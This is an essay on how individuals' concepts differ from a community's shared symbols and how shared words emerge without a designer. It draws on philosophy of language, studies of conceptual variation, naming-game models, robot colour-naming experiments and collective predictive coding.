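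A group's answers can change gradually even if each person's category has a sharp boundary, because those boundaries may be in slightly different places. In that case, the experiment would have found that people differ in what they include in a category. To tell whether individual categories are also gradual, researchers have to ask the same people twice. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg did this in 1978, with a month between the two sessions, and found that people often changed their answers about borderline cases. So individuals seem unsure where their own categories end.

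However, the community's use of "cup" is blurred in the same way. The sound of the word is discrete, but the range of things English speakers call cups fades into mugs on one side and bowls on the other. The difference between discrete and graded is therefore between a word and a category, not between a community and a person. The 2018 survey by Taniguchi and colleagues describes the concepts that people and some animals form as discrete, because each is distinguishable from the others, but denies that the brain contains discrete tokens. Both statements can be true if distinct categories are built from graded activity.

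Changing the format of its categories would also help the household robot little. Its designer could replace the definition of a cup with scores from 0 to 1 that rate every vessel in the kitchen as a cup. The robot would then have blurred categories, as people do, but it would still misunderstand the grandfather if it used the same scores for the whole family.

### Saussure's dictionary and Frege's telescope

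Saussure seems the obvious source for a distinction between what is in one person's mind and what the community shares. He distinguished *language*, the system of signs that a community shares, from *speaking*, what individuals do when they use it. Language, in his account, is a storehouse that members of a community fill by talking to one another, and it is "not complete in any speaker". Speaking is individual and deliberate. He compared language to a symphony, which stays the same work however many mistakes the musicians make in playing it. By that comparison, the grandfather's bowl would be a mistake in performance that leaves the language unchanged.

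A few pages later Saussure described language differently, as a sum of impressions in every brain, almost like a dictionary of which everyone has an identical copy. He wrote this as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 ... = 1, where the speakers add up to a single collective pattern. This contradicts the third premise, because if everyone has the same complete dictionary, language is complete in each speaker. His earlier, more cautious claim that speakers connect the same signs with the same concepts approximately and not exactly supports the premise.

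Saussure also divided the individual from the social differently than the survey does. For him, the individual side consists of acts, namely choosing what to say and moving the mouth to say it. Most of what a speaker has in mind about words belongs to the social side, because the speaker learned it from other people.

The German logician Gottlob Frege came closer to the survey's contrast. In an 1892 essay he distinguished the thing a word refers to, the word's *sense*, which is the way it presents that thing, and the *idea* a person connects with the word. He said that a painter, a horseman and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse. Each idea belongs to one mind, but all three people can grasp the same sense. Frege compared this to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the referent, the image inside the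 telescope is the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is the idea. The image in the telescope shows the moon from only one position, but several people can look at it, whereas each retinal image belongs to one observer.

Frege therefore accepted that people's ideas differ but denied that this affects meaning. He would have said that the grandfather and his granddaughter may picture different vessels and still grasp the same sense. Fregean senses are also a poor match for the survey's shared symbol system, because Frege thought they existed independently of anyone's thinking. A community could discover them but couldn't create or revise them.

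Frege argued against the view that concepts are in people's heads. As Glock summarises the argument in *Concepts*, this view can't do justice to the fact that different people share the same concept. Defenders of the view reply by distinguishing types from tokens. Two printed copies of the word "cup" are separate tokens of one type, and two people might likewise have separate tokens of one concept. Glock thinks this reply fails to answer Frege's objection.

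### One person's network

Steels gives the clearest statement of a difference in content. In his account, each person keeps a network of symbols, objects and concepts, which he called a *semiotic network*. Some of its links are purely personal. On photo-sharing websites, for example, people may label a picture of a dog "New York" because that is where they took it.

Steels held that even people who talk to each other every day have different networks, because each person's network depends on their own history. He called all the networks in a population together a *semiotic landscape*. On this view, a community's symbols exist only in its members' networks. Saussure's storehouse, by contrast, is complete only in the group.

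Two people's networks are unlikely to match in every detail, so the premise depends on whether they differ in more than stray memories.

### How often two people share a concept

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. In the animal half, each person got one target, such as a finch, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, they chose the animal more similar to the target. Every pair came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not guessing.

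The researchers then grouped people by their answers and counted each group as one version of the concept. Their statistical method didn't fix the number of groups in advance, but added one only when that explained the answers much better. They assumed that members of the same group would agree about as often as people agreed with themselves. The method found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, they used ecologists' formula for estimating how many species live in a forest from the ones caught. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 50.

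Many versions of a concept were rare, so the chance that two random people share a version is a better measure than the number of versions. This chance was between 14 and 70 per cent for animals and between 13 and 33 per cent for politicians. Marti and colleagues concluded that most people one meets will have a measurably different concept. This is right for every politician they tested, but for the animal at 70 per cent, two people would usually share the same concept.

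They also reported that a random pair was as likely to disagree as to agree, based on a figure that averaged 50 per cent and ranged from 33 to 62. But 33 per cent is too low to be a plain count of matching answers, because if a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, two random people match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. The grouping results are more reliable.

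In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered 105 yes-or-no questions about each of two animals or two politicians, such as whether a finch is smart. Their answers yielded 6 to 11 versions of the concept of each animal and 6 to 16 of each politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who are divided in this way might agree about seals and disagree about what "graceful" means.

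People badly overestimated how many others agreed with them. They guessed that about two-thirds would give the same answer, almost regardless of the true number, even when hardly anybody agreed.

It's less clear that these are differences in what the word means. Someone who finds a seal more like a penguin than a whale may know that seals are mammals but care more about where animals live. In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) found that some people consistently matched animals by biological class, while others relied on it much less. Those who favoured class for animals also tended to say that a train is more like a motorcycle than a platform, though the correlation was modest (0.33). So part of the variation comes from people's general habits of comparison, which would show up in almost any word tested.

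Duan and Lupyan then tested whether the habit affects communication. One person wrote three clues for a word, and another tried to guess the word. For "truck", one set of clues was "loaded", "wheels" and "heavy". Pairs with more similar habits guessed right slightly more often, but the confidence interval for this effect reached zero, and the benefit appeared mainly when both people leaned towards class. Unlike people in normal conversation, the players couldn't ask each other questions.

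They describe an older survey that comes closer to the example of the grandfather's cup, because it asked what people count under a word. An official US questionnaire asks whether the respondent has smoked at least 100 cigarettes. When Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked people in 2000 what they had taken this to mean, about half had counted only puffs they inhaled. While 23 per cent had counted only cigarettes they finished, 54 per cent had counted a cigarette after a single puff. Across 37 concepts, on average only 51 per cent of people chose the most common interpretation. People agreed on the clear cases but differed on the borderline ones, which they had to decide on to answer the questionnaire.

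Larger collections of language also show variation between people. *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings* compared the writing of 500 users of the online forum Reddit, each of whom had written millions of words, and found significant differences in how they used words. Psychologists have often missed such variation because they get a word's standard properties by averaging many people's ratings, which hides individual differences, as the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts notes.

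### Are abstract words more personal?

In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (2021), Wang and Bi found that people differ more in what a word means to them as words become more abstract. They tested 90 words on 20 adults, and the pattern appeared both in ratings of how the words relate to one another and in scans of brain activity. The words were Chinese nouns, ranging from physical objects to logical notions such as "effect", according to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*. The result might be expected, since people can't point to justice, as they can to a cup, to check that they mean the same thing.

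Newer work makes the brain evidence doubtful. Botch and Finn, in *Neural representations of concrete concepts enable identification of individuals*, analysed scans of people listening to four stories. The brain patterns related to concrete language were stable across stories and fairly distinctive of each listener, while those for abstract language varied. If one person's response to abstract words varies that much, a mismatch between two people is weak evidence that they mean different things.

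A larger study has since found the opposite of Wang and Bi's result. In *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) scanned three groups of 44, 44 and 23 people as they rated how familiar they were with a total of 806 nouns. In all three groups, brain patterns were more alike across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. In one network of regions, the correlations between a noun's concreteness and the similarity of people's patterns were -0.65, -0.46 and -0.38 across the three groups. Mazurchuk and colleagues suggest that abstract words rest on social and emotional experience, which people also have in common.

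Similar brain activity is only indirect evidence of similar meaning, since two people could respond alike to the word "justice" while disagreeing about what is just. Wang and Bi's ratings still support the expected pattern, but they come from only 20 people. Marti and colleagues found more distinct concepts of politicians than of animals, though politicians are no more abstract than animals. Their result fits better with the idea that people differ most over whatever they argue about. This resembles Hall's finding that viewers' readings of the news cluster by social position.

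### Fodor's objection

If concepts differ this much, it is hard to see how people can think the same thing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Harnad criticized over symbol grounding, raised this objection. He required concepts to be *public*, meaning that different people must be able to have the same one. Duhau Girola notes that the requirement also applies to one person at different times, such as the daughter before and after she got her flask.

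*Are Concepts Public?* (Lalumera, 2005) quotes and analyses an argument by Fodor. If everybody else's concept of water differed from his, Fodor said, it would be literally true that "only I have ever wanted a drink of water". The psychological law that thirsty people seek water would apply to him alone, because nobody else could want what he wants. Nobody else could state the law either, since their word "water" would express another concept. People would also need shared concepts to agree or disagree. If the grandfather says that the bowl is a cup and his granddaughter says it isn't, they contradict each other only if they are using the same concept.

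Fodor used this to attack theories that identify a concept with a person's ability to sort things or with knowledge about them, because such abilities and knowledge vary. On his own theory, a concept has no internal parts, and anyone whose thoughts connect with dogs in the right way has the concept of a dog, whatever else they believe about dogs. Marti and colleagues would then have measured differences in what people believe about finches, while everyone had the same concept of a finch. Much of the dispute depends on whether beliefs are part of concepts, since otherwise the experiments are weak evidence that concepts differ from person to person.

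Three replies are meant to explain communication while keeping the variation. They work well for "cup" and less well for a contested word such as "justice". Suppose two brothers are dividing their mother's estate. The elder nursed her for years and thinks justice means giving people what they have earned. The younger is poor and thinks it means giving people what they need.

Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz argued that people's concepts need only be similar. Two people can represent a cat using some of the same features, they said, and this explains why they behave alike. Fodor answered that similarity depends on identity. Two concepts of a cat are similar if their owners share beliefs about cats, but to share the belief that cats have fur, they must already share the concept of fur. If their concepts of fur are only similar, that similarity needs explaining too. Lalumera replied that the overlap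 need not consist of beliefs, because people may share stored images, remembered examples and other things that are not themselves concepts.

This is convincing for "cup", since the family have the same kind of eyes and hands and have used the same crockery, but justice has no shape to remember. The brothers' ideas of justice do overlap, because both think it concerns who should get what and rules out favouritism. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar point when he distinguished a shared *concept* of justice from people's rival *conceptions* of it. But the overlap consists of further concepts, such as favouritism, so Fodor's question comes up again. Shared feelings, such as resentment at being cheated, might answer it if Mazurchuk and colleagues are right about what abstract words rest on.

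Steels thought the best we can hope for is that people's networks are coordinated enough for them to act together. If he asks for the wine and someone passes the vinegar, both learn that the bottles look alike and become more careful. Hawkins (2022) describes a speaker who considers which meanings a particular partner is likely to have in mind, instead of relying on a fixed dictionary.

Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, went further and argued that people may not need similar concepts to communicate. They built computer models of word meaning from different collections of text, each standing in for one speaker's experience. Adjusting the models to match human ratings of word similarity more closely didn't reliably make their overall structures more alike. Models could also fit together better by using features that had little in common. Kabbach and Herbelot concluded that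 people need compatible concepts, which is a weaker condition than agreement. Suppose one person thinks a cup must have a handle and another thinks it must be for hot drinks. In a house where every vessel for hot drinks has a handle and no other vessel does, they will never discover that their concepts differ. The paper's evidence comes from programs trained on text, but the distinction between compatibility and agreement is useful for people too.

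Coordination over "cup" also corrects itself, because the wrong vessel arrives and somebody complains, but coordination over "justice" may hide a difference. The brothers could each tell the lawyer that they only want a just settlement, and believe for months that they agree. People tend to overestimate agreement, which makes this more likely. The brothers could also split the money equally without agreeing about what is just. Coordination therefore explains how they cooperate, but not how they can contradict each other.

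The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is about more than a word by banning the word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If the grandfather and his granddaughter give up "cup", they have nothing to argue about, since both know that the vessel is a bowl without a handle and that he drinks tea from it. The brothers still disagree about who should get the house if they give up "justice", so they share a question even though they connect different standards with the word.

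**Reference is shared.** Lalumera separated three senses in which concepts can be public. Two people might think about the same thing in exactly the same way, as Fodor's argument assumed, or in similar ways, or they might merely think about the same thing. She argued that the last is enough to start communication. People who associate quite different images with the Eiffel Tower can still point to the same tower, and talking about it makes their concepts more similar.

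It is harder to tell what someone refers to with "cup" than with a tower's name, because "cup" does not refer to a single object. The grandfather might be referring to what the family calls cups and mistakenly counting bowls among them, or he might be referring accurately to a larger class of his own. For "justice", people disagree about whether there is a common referent at all. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what justice requires can say that both brothers are trying to describe it. Someone who doubts this has to find something else the brothers share, perhaps the question they are trying to settle.

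These replies weaken Fodor's objection considerably, but it still rules out one reading of the premise, on which each person's concepts are so private that no two people ever think the same thing. The premise doesn't need to be that strong. Fodor's requirements are compatible with differences of format and location, and with people sharing many concepts but understanding them differently.

### Elms, beeches and arthritis

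Hilary Putnam admitted in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was the same, roughly a large tree that loses its leaves in autumn. But when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he called a beech an elm he was wrong. Nothing in his head could explain why the two words referred to different trees, so he concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

According to Putnam, a community divides up the work of determining what words refer to, just as it divides up other work. He called this the *division of linguistic labour*. Many people wear gold rings, but only some can test whether a ring is gold, and the rest rely on them. Similarly, Putnam and a botanist can both use "elm" for the same trees, although only the botanist can pick those trees out.

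Tyler Burge extended the argument in 1979 from words to thoughts. A patient with arthritis in several joints comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge took this to show that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, even though he didn't fully understand the word.

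Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and private history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers pains in the thigh. There his belief would be true, but it wouldn't be about arthritis, because nobody in that community has our concept. Nothing inside the man has changed, so the difference in what he thinks must come from the people around him.

Both philosophers strongly support the claim that what a person has in mind and what the community shares differ in location. The meaning of "elm" depends on trees, botanists and ordinary speakers, so no one person's head contains everything that settles it. This result is stronger than the one Steels's landscape gives, because a complete collection of everyone's networks might still leave out the trees.

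Their arguments count against the difference of content, or at least against the usual way of stating it. If Burge is right, the patient has the community's concept but grasps it incompletely, rather than having a private concept that covers thighs. Many of the differences psychologists have measured could be of this sort. Two people could both be thinking about seals but know, believe or notice different things about them. A person's understanding would then differ from what the community shares, but the person would often still mean the same thing.

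Some philosophers resist this by pointing out that the patient is ready to accept correction. That readiness is in his head, and it ties him to the doctor's usage. If he had replied that he would call any such pain arthritis, whatever doctors said, it would be much more natural to say he meant something of his own. On this view, an individual adopts the community's meaning by deferring to it, and people can defer for some words and not for others.

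The family has no expert on cups. If the granddaughter corrects her grandfather, he may accept that he has been using the word "cup" wrongly, or he may say that a cup is whatever one drinks tea from and carry on. Even where experts exist, people don't always defer to them. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable, not a fruit, for tax purposes. As Marti and colleagues recount, the court held that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of the word and not the botanical one.

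Deference helps even less with "justice". A judge can tell the brothers how the law divides an estate, but the younger can answer that the ruling is unjust. The judge will understand him, whereas the patient who insists that he has arthritis in his thigh is only confused. Both brothers got the word from their community, which has not settled what justice requires.

The household robot has to keep track of what each person understands by a word as well as what the word means. Burge might say that the grandfather's word "cup" means what the family's does and that he misapplies it to bowls. Even so, when he asks for a cup of tea, the robot should bring him the bowl.

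## How individuals arrive at shared symbols without a designer

People's private categories differ, and for most words nobody has the authority to settle the meaning. Yet speakers of a language share thousands of words well enough to shop, argue and raise children together. Critics of fixed symbol systems have to explain how people come to share these words. Otherwise, a defender of the household robot's designer could argue that someone has to write the list of symbols.

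### The loop between speakers and their language

In 2015, Taniguchi and colleagues explained shared symbols as an *emergent symbol system*, which people build by interacting with the world and one another and which none of them controls. Each person first forms categories by sensing and moving, as Piaget described in children. People then align their categories and words as they try to make themselves understood in conversation. This upward process is called *organization*, and it is paired with a downward process called *constraint*, in which inherited usage puts pressure on each speaker.

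The flask shows both organization and constraint. Organization happens when the daughter groups it with the things she drinks from and calls it her cup, and her mother starts asking whether she has packed her cup. Constraint happens when her brother, who thinks of it as a flask, says "cup" too after a week because then people know which thing he means. His saying it adds to the pressure on the next person to do the same.

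Taniguchi and colleagues took their idea of emergence from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that a higher level of organisation determines what the level below leaves open. Colour words fit this well. Human vision rules out many ways of dividing colours but leaves many possible, and the habits of a community determine which one a child learns.

The hard step is the upward one, from private categories to shared symbols. According to *On Parallelism in Music and Language* (Taniguchi, 2025), a person's private categories are not yet symbols for communicating with others. They become part of a symbol system only through coordination, and people must coordinate without seeing into each other's minds. The loop includes this coordination but doesn't specify what a person does on hearing an unfamiliar word. Researchers have filled that gap with *naming games*, simple models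 in which players follow explicit rules until they agree on what to call things.

### A naming game with four players

*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a version of the game with about as few rules as possible. The players have one object to name, and each keeps a list of words for it, initially empty. Each game involves two randomly chosen players, a speaker and a hearer.

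1. The speaker says a word picked at random from their own list. If the list is empty, the speaker invents a word.
2. If the hearer has that word too, the game succeeds, and both players delete every other word from their lists.
3. If the hearer doesn't have it, the game fails, and the hearer adds the word.

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cal and Dot share a kitchen and have bought a gadget that none of them has a name for. One possible run goes like this.

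| Game | Who speaks to whom | Word | Result | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada to Ben | wabu (new) | fails | wabu | wabu | – | – |
| 2 | Cal to Dot | teko (new) | fails | wabu | wabu | teko | teko |
| 3 | Ben to Cal | wabu | fails | wabu | wabu | teko, wabu | teko |
| 4 | Dot to Ada | teko | fails | wabu, teko | wabu | teko, wabu | teko |
| 5 | Cal to Ada | wabu | succeeds | wabu | wabu | wabu | teko |
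| 6 | Ben to Dot | wabu | fails | wabu | wabu | wabu | teko, wabu |
| 7 | Ada to Dot | wabu | succeeds | wabu | wabu | wabu | wabu |

After seven games everyone says "wabu", though nobody took a vote or knew what the whole household was saying. In the fifth game Cal could just as easily have said "teko". Ada also knew that word, so she, Cal and Dot would then have had only "teko" on their lists, and Ben's list would have been different.

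The same thing happens on a large scale. Baronchelli reports simulations with 2,000 players, averaged over 300 runs. At first, pairs with empty lists invent words, about one for every two players, which produces roughly a thousand names for the object. Failed games then spread these words, and the lists grow longer. Once the lists overlap enough, successful games delete words faster than failures add them, and the population settles quite abruptly on one name.

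The number of games needed to reach agreement grows roughly with the population size raised to the power 1.5. Doubling the population therefore takes about 2.8 times as many games, or 1.4 times as many for each player. The number of words each player must remember at the busiest point also grows, in proportion to the square root of the population size. This memory load stops growing with the population if each player talks only to a fixed number of neighbours. But if the neighbours stand in a line, doubling the population takes eight times as many games. Networks in which a short chain of acquaintances connects any two people need relatively few games and little memory.

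Whether players reach agreement depends on the rules. In a variant with a parameter for how much players trust one another, a population can stay permanently split into camps.

### Robots that invent their own colour words

Ada and the others never had to work out what the gadget was, but Steels and his group, at the University of Brussels and a Sony laboratory in Paris, wanted robots to develop the categories as well as the words. Their robots, which included the humanoid QRIO, could already walk, avoid obstacles, point and extract colour information from a camera image. They also had a script for playing a game together, but no colour categories or words.

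In the colour-guessing game, two robots approach a table of coloured samples. One of them, chosen at random as speaker, privately picks a sample and looks for a category that covers it and none of the others. Each category consists of a typical colour, called a prototype, and the region of similar colours around it. Suppose the samples are green, pale blue and dark blue, and the speaker picks the dark blue one. If its only blue category covers both blues, it can't single out its choice, so it adds a new prototype and adjusts the boundaries in later games.

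The speaker then says its word for the category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima". The hearer finds its own category for the word and points to the sample that fits. The game succeeds if the speaker confirms that this is the sample it meant. A hearer that doesn't know the word uses the speaker's feedback to guess what it might mean.

Each robot keeps a score for every link between a word and a category. After a successful game, it raises the score of the link it used and lowers the scores of competing links. After a failure, it lowers the score of the link it used. Robots use the words with high scores more often, which gives those words more chances to succeed. Categories have scores too, and a colour category's score falls if it keeps leading to misunderstandings.

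Steels reports a run with 20 agents. As the games went on, they got better at telling samples apart and at guessing which sample the speaker meant, until they succeeded almost every time. Their colour categories also became more alike, but he says they will "never be absolutely identical". Agents that only practised telling samples apart, without talking, learned to do so equally well, but their categories varied much more.

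That comparison is good evidence for the downward half of the loop, because it shows that talk reshapes private categories as well as spreading labels. It also illustrates the social claim, since two agents can use "wabado" successfully for months while drawing its boundary in slightly different places. Steels's group often ran several agents in turn on the same robot body, so different histories are enough to produce these differences, even when the agents share the same sensors.

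When asked after a talk whether these experiments modelled a lifetime's learning or the evolution of language, Steels said the process was cultural and fast. He said that new agents joining an established group mostly learn the existing words because they hear those more often. They don't need a rule requiring them to conform. Experiments with "bouba" and "kiki" suggest that many people would agree on which of two made-up words suits a jagged shape and which a smooth one, though Steels guessed otherwise when asked. His robots combine syllables at random, so their words lack even this small natural link between sound and shape.

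Steels said plainly that he had no evidence that people coordinate in the same way, and left that question to psychologists.

### People naming figures and faces

Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs ran one of the best-known experiments on how people arrive at shared symbols, reported in *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986). They gave both partners in eight pairs of students the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric pieces. The partners couldn't see each other, and one described the figures so that the other could put the cards in the same order. Each pair did this six times with the same figures.

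In the first round the person describing needed about 41 words per figure, and in the sixth about 8. One figure was first described as a person ice skating with both arms stuck out in front, and ended up as "the ice skater". The other partner contributed by asking questions, suggesting descriptions or simply saying "okay". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that partners settle on a reference together, with one proposing and the other accepting. Both already spoke English, so they created only a private agreement about which phrase went with which figure.

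Two people can easily agree on a symbol if they can question each other. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether larger groups could agree without anyone trying to make the group agree. They asked groups of people recruited online to name a photograph of a face. In every round, the software paired up players, who typed a name at the same time without seeing each other's choice. If the names matched, each player earned 50 cents; if not, each lost 25 cents. Players then saw only the two names from their own pair. They didn't know the group's size and earned nothing for agreeing as a group.

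The outcome depended on who met whom. In some groups of 24, each player kept meeting the same four others. These players did well early on, with some groups reaching a 50 per cent success rate by the fourth round. But they split into local clusters using different names, and after 25 rounds their success rate was still no higher than 75 per cent. On average, the most popular name had reached only a third of the group. In other groups, any player could meet any other. These players did worse at first, but by round 12 a single name had spread to over 60 per cent of the group, and it reached everybody between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 showed the same contrast, and one fully mixed group of 96 agreed about as quickly as the groups of 24.

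Every group proposed more names than it had players, so the players weren't just converging on an obviously popular name. The results also looked the same when players had to choose from a fixed list of ten names shown in random order.

Camps can form when people mostly talk to the same few others, because such a group can quickly settle on its own word and keep it, as the family did with the flask.

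Centola and Baronchelli, with Joshua Becker and Devon Brackbill, then studied how a group abandons a name it has already settled on. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), they let ten online groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name, then added players working for the researchers who always used a different one. When these players made up about a quarter of the group or more, most of the others switched. Smaller minorities failed to change the group's choice. The researchers expected the threshold to vary from one setting to another.

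This finding slightly weakens the claim that nobody controls a word. A stubborn and well-organised quarter of a small group can deliberately replace the group's word. In a family of five, that would take two people, but in a language with millions of speakers, most reformers could not recruit a quarter of them.

### When should a listener accept a word?

Hearers in the minimal naming game add any word they hear, however badly it fits. Real listeners are more selective, and the *Metropolis-Hastings naming game* models this with a rule for deciding whether to accept a word. It is named after a standard statistical method for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly.

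Two players look at the same thing, and each privately assigns it to a category. One player, the speaker, proposes a word, and the probability of choosing a given word reflects how well it fits the speaker's own perception. The listener either switches to the proposed word or keeps the one it already had for the thing. Both then update what they know and swap roles. Nobody rewards them or tells them whether they were right.

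The *fit* of a word is the probability that the listener would perceive the thing this way if the word really applied to it. The listener accepts with this probability:

*the fit of the proposed word divided by the fit of the current word, or 1 if that is smaller*

Suppose the grandfather and granddaughter are looking at a wide vessel with a small handle. She calls it a bowl, a word whose fit for her is 0.5. He proposes "cup", whose fit for her is 0.2. She accepts with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If she had been calling it a cup and he had proposed "bowl", the ratio would have been 2.5, which counts as 1, so she would certainly have switched, as a listener following this rule always does when the proposed word fits better.

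Accepting a word that fits worse is how a listener takes the speaker's evidence into account. Suppose the fit of "cup" is 0.6 for the grandfather and 0.2 for the other person, and the fit of "bowl" is 0.1 for the grandfather and 0.5 for the other person. Someone who knew both people's fits, and had no other reason to prefer either word, would multiply them to get 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "cup" and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "bowl". "Cup" should therefore get 0.12 out of 0.17, or about 71 per cent.

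The game gives the same answer, although the players exchange only words and not their evidence. The grandfather proposes "cup" six times in seven and "bowl" once in seven, in proportion to how well each word fits his own evidence. When the granddaughter is saying "bowl", she switches to "cup" with probability 6/7 × 0.4, or about 0.34. When she is saying "cup", she switches back with probability 1/7 × 1, or about 0.14. Over many games she therefore says "cup" about 0.34/0.48, or 71 per cent, of the time. This result reflects both people's evidence, because his affects how often he proposes each word and hers affects how often she accepts it.

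This calculation assumes that their perceptions and categories stay the same while they play. In the full game both players keep learning, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

### Collective predictive coding

Many neuroscientists think that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect next and revises its picture of the world when a prediction fails, a process they call *predictive coding*. Taniguchi (2024), in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, extended this idea from one brain to a society. He proposed that symbol systems, above all languages, emerge in a way that makes all members' experiences as predictable as possible, and that naming games spread the necessary calculation across people. Each person is then somewhat like a sense organ of the group. One member of the family sees the vessel from across the kitchen, another feels how hot it gets, and the word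 they settle on draws on both experiences.

*Beyond Individuals* (Taniguchi, 2025) argues that a group that shares a language can count as a single entity that makes predictions. Taniguchi has also used this hypothesis, called collective predictive coding, to explain why language models capture so much information about the world.

Mathematically, the two-player game combines both people's evidence correctly under the stated conditions, but the hypothesis that human languages work the same way has to be tested empirically. *Collective predictive coding as model of science* says that if the hypothesis holds, human language collectively encodes what many observers have learned about the world. Theorists also choose what the aim of the process is. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game* points out that other researchers start from different aims, with some assuming that the goal is for everyone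 to use the same sign for the same object, and others that it is for a listener to pick out the object the speaker means.

In the face-naming experiment, groups reached full agreement on a name for a stranger's photograph, even though the name they chose carried no information about the face. This result fits the hypothesis poorly. Taniguchi could reply that players were learning to predict one another, and that other people's words are part of what we experience. That is fair, but it means a word can spread without carrying information about the object it names, and the interesting part of the hypothesis was its claim that language stores such information.

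### Do people follow the rule?

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, tested whether people accept and reject names as that algorithm predicts. Twenty people, in ten pairs, sat in separate rooms with laptops. Each person first sorted 15 colour images into five categories labelled A to E. The partners then took turns naming images with these letters. After each name, the other partner pressed a button to accept or reject it and could then revise their own sorting.

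Nobody can observe a fit directly, so the researchers used a statistical model of each person's sorting and naming to calculate the acceptance probability that the rule would give. People accepted proposals more often when this probability was higher. The rule predicted their decisions significantly better than a model in which listeners accept every proposal with the same fixed probability, and better than three other formulas.

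Beating the fixed probability is easy, since anyone paying attention will reject a badly fitting name more often than a good one. The wins over the other formulas mean more, because they favour this particular ratio over other ways of using the same information. But the sample was only ten pairs, and the instructions steered people towards the behaviour the researchers were looking for. The researchers told participants that sharing names was crucial and that they should accept a partner's name or keep their own, whichever made their sorting more accurate. The experiment is decent evidence about how people weigh a proposed name, but it isn't evidence that languages began this way.

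### What looking at the same thing contributes

The players in all these games know which object they are naming. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, November 2026) examines how much follows from that fact alone. In psychology, *joint attention* means that two people attend to the same thing and both know that they do. Infants follow other people's gaze and point at things before they know many words, and infants who do this more learn words faster later.

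A small example illustrates the paper's central idea. Suppose half the things on a table are cups and half are plates, and each of two people has a 90 per cent chance of perceiving a thing correctly. If they are looking at the same thing, both perceive a cup with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. If they are looking at separate things, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Perceptions that agree are thus 1.64 times as likely when the thing is shared, and perceptions that disagree are 0.36 times as likely. Looking at the same object therefore makes two people's private perceptions correlated even before they communicate. The paper measures this correlation by the logarithm of the ratio.

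The 0.41 is also a sum of two parts, one for the case where the thing is a cup (0.405) and one for the case where it is a plate (0.005). If the world comes in kinds, the joint probability always splits into one part for each kind. A label that records the kind can then serve both people as a word, and each can attach it to their own perceptions. But two people looking at the same chipped cup may both notice the chip, which "cup" doesn't record. The simulations used a simpler model that ignores any connection between the two people's perceptions that the label doesn't capture.

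The result depends on several assumptions. The model takes the common object as given and doesn't explain how two people come to look at the same thing, know that they are doing so, or want to share it. It also assumes that the world contains a limited number of kinds in fixed proportions, and that each person's expectations match, on average, what they observe. A sceptic about fixed categories might object to the limited number of kinds, but the researchers offer this as a model of how people could simplify the world, without claiming that the world really consists of such kinds.

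In their first simulation, two agents observed 256 three-dimensional objects of four kinds, each agent seeing a different flat projection of them. Each agent started with its own groups and arbitrary names for them, and the two then played the Metropolis-Hastings game. The researchers scored how well each agent's groups matched the real kinds, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Over 16 runs the agents averaged 0.92, about as well as a method that had access to both agents' private information. Agreement between the agents' words, measured on a similar scale, was 0.97.

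Agents that accepted every proposal scored only 0.47 for matching the real kinds, worse than the 0.65 of agents that never communicated, because they also took on their partners' errors. Agents gain more from the conversation when they weigh each word against their own perception, so the downward half of the loop evidently works better when people can resist it.

A second simulation used images of ten scanned fruits and vegetables, which the two agents saw from different angles. With the acceptance rule, they scored 0.83 for matching the real types and gave the same word to the same item 93 per cent of the time. With automatic acceptance, the figures were 0.54 and 61 per cent. The agents had trained on the images used for scoring, so the results don't show whether they could name new examples. Communication also helped in groups of up to 16, but the researchers gave all the agents in those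 groups a common set of starting labels, and the mathematical guarantee for two players doesn't extend to larger groups.

### What the designers still decided

Researchers designed every one of these games, which could make "without a designer" sound like a cheat. The question is which things they decided.

| Experiment | What the players settled | What the researchers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal naming game | Which word wins | One object that players can point to, no word with two meanings, when to add and delete words |
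| Colour-guessing game | Colour categories and words for them | The script, the samples, pointing, how scores change, the aim of telling samples apart |
| Describing tangrams | A short phrase for each figure | The figures, who describes and who arranges (the players brought English) |
| Naming a face | One name for the face, or several rival ones | The photograph, the payments, who could meet whom |
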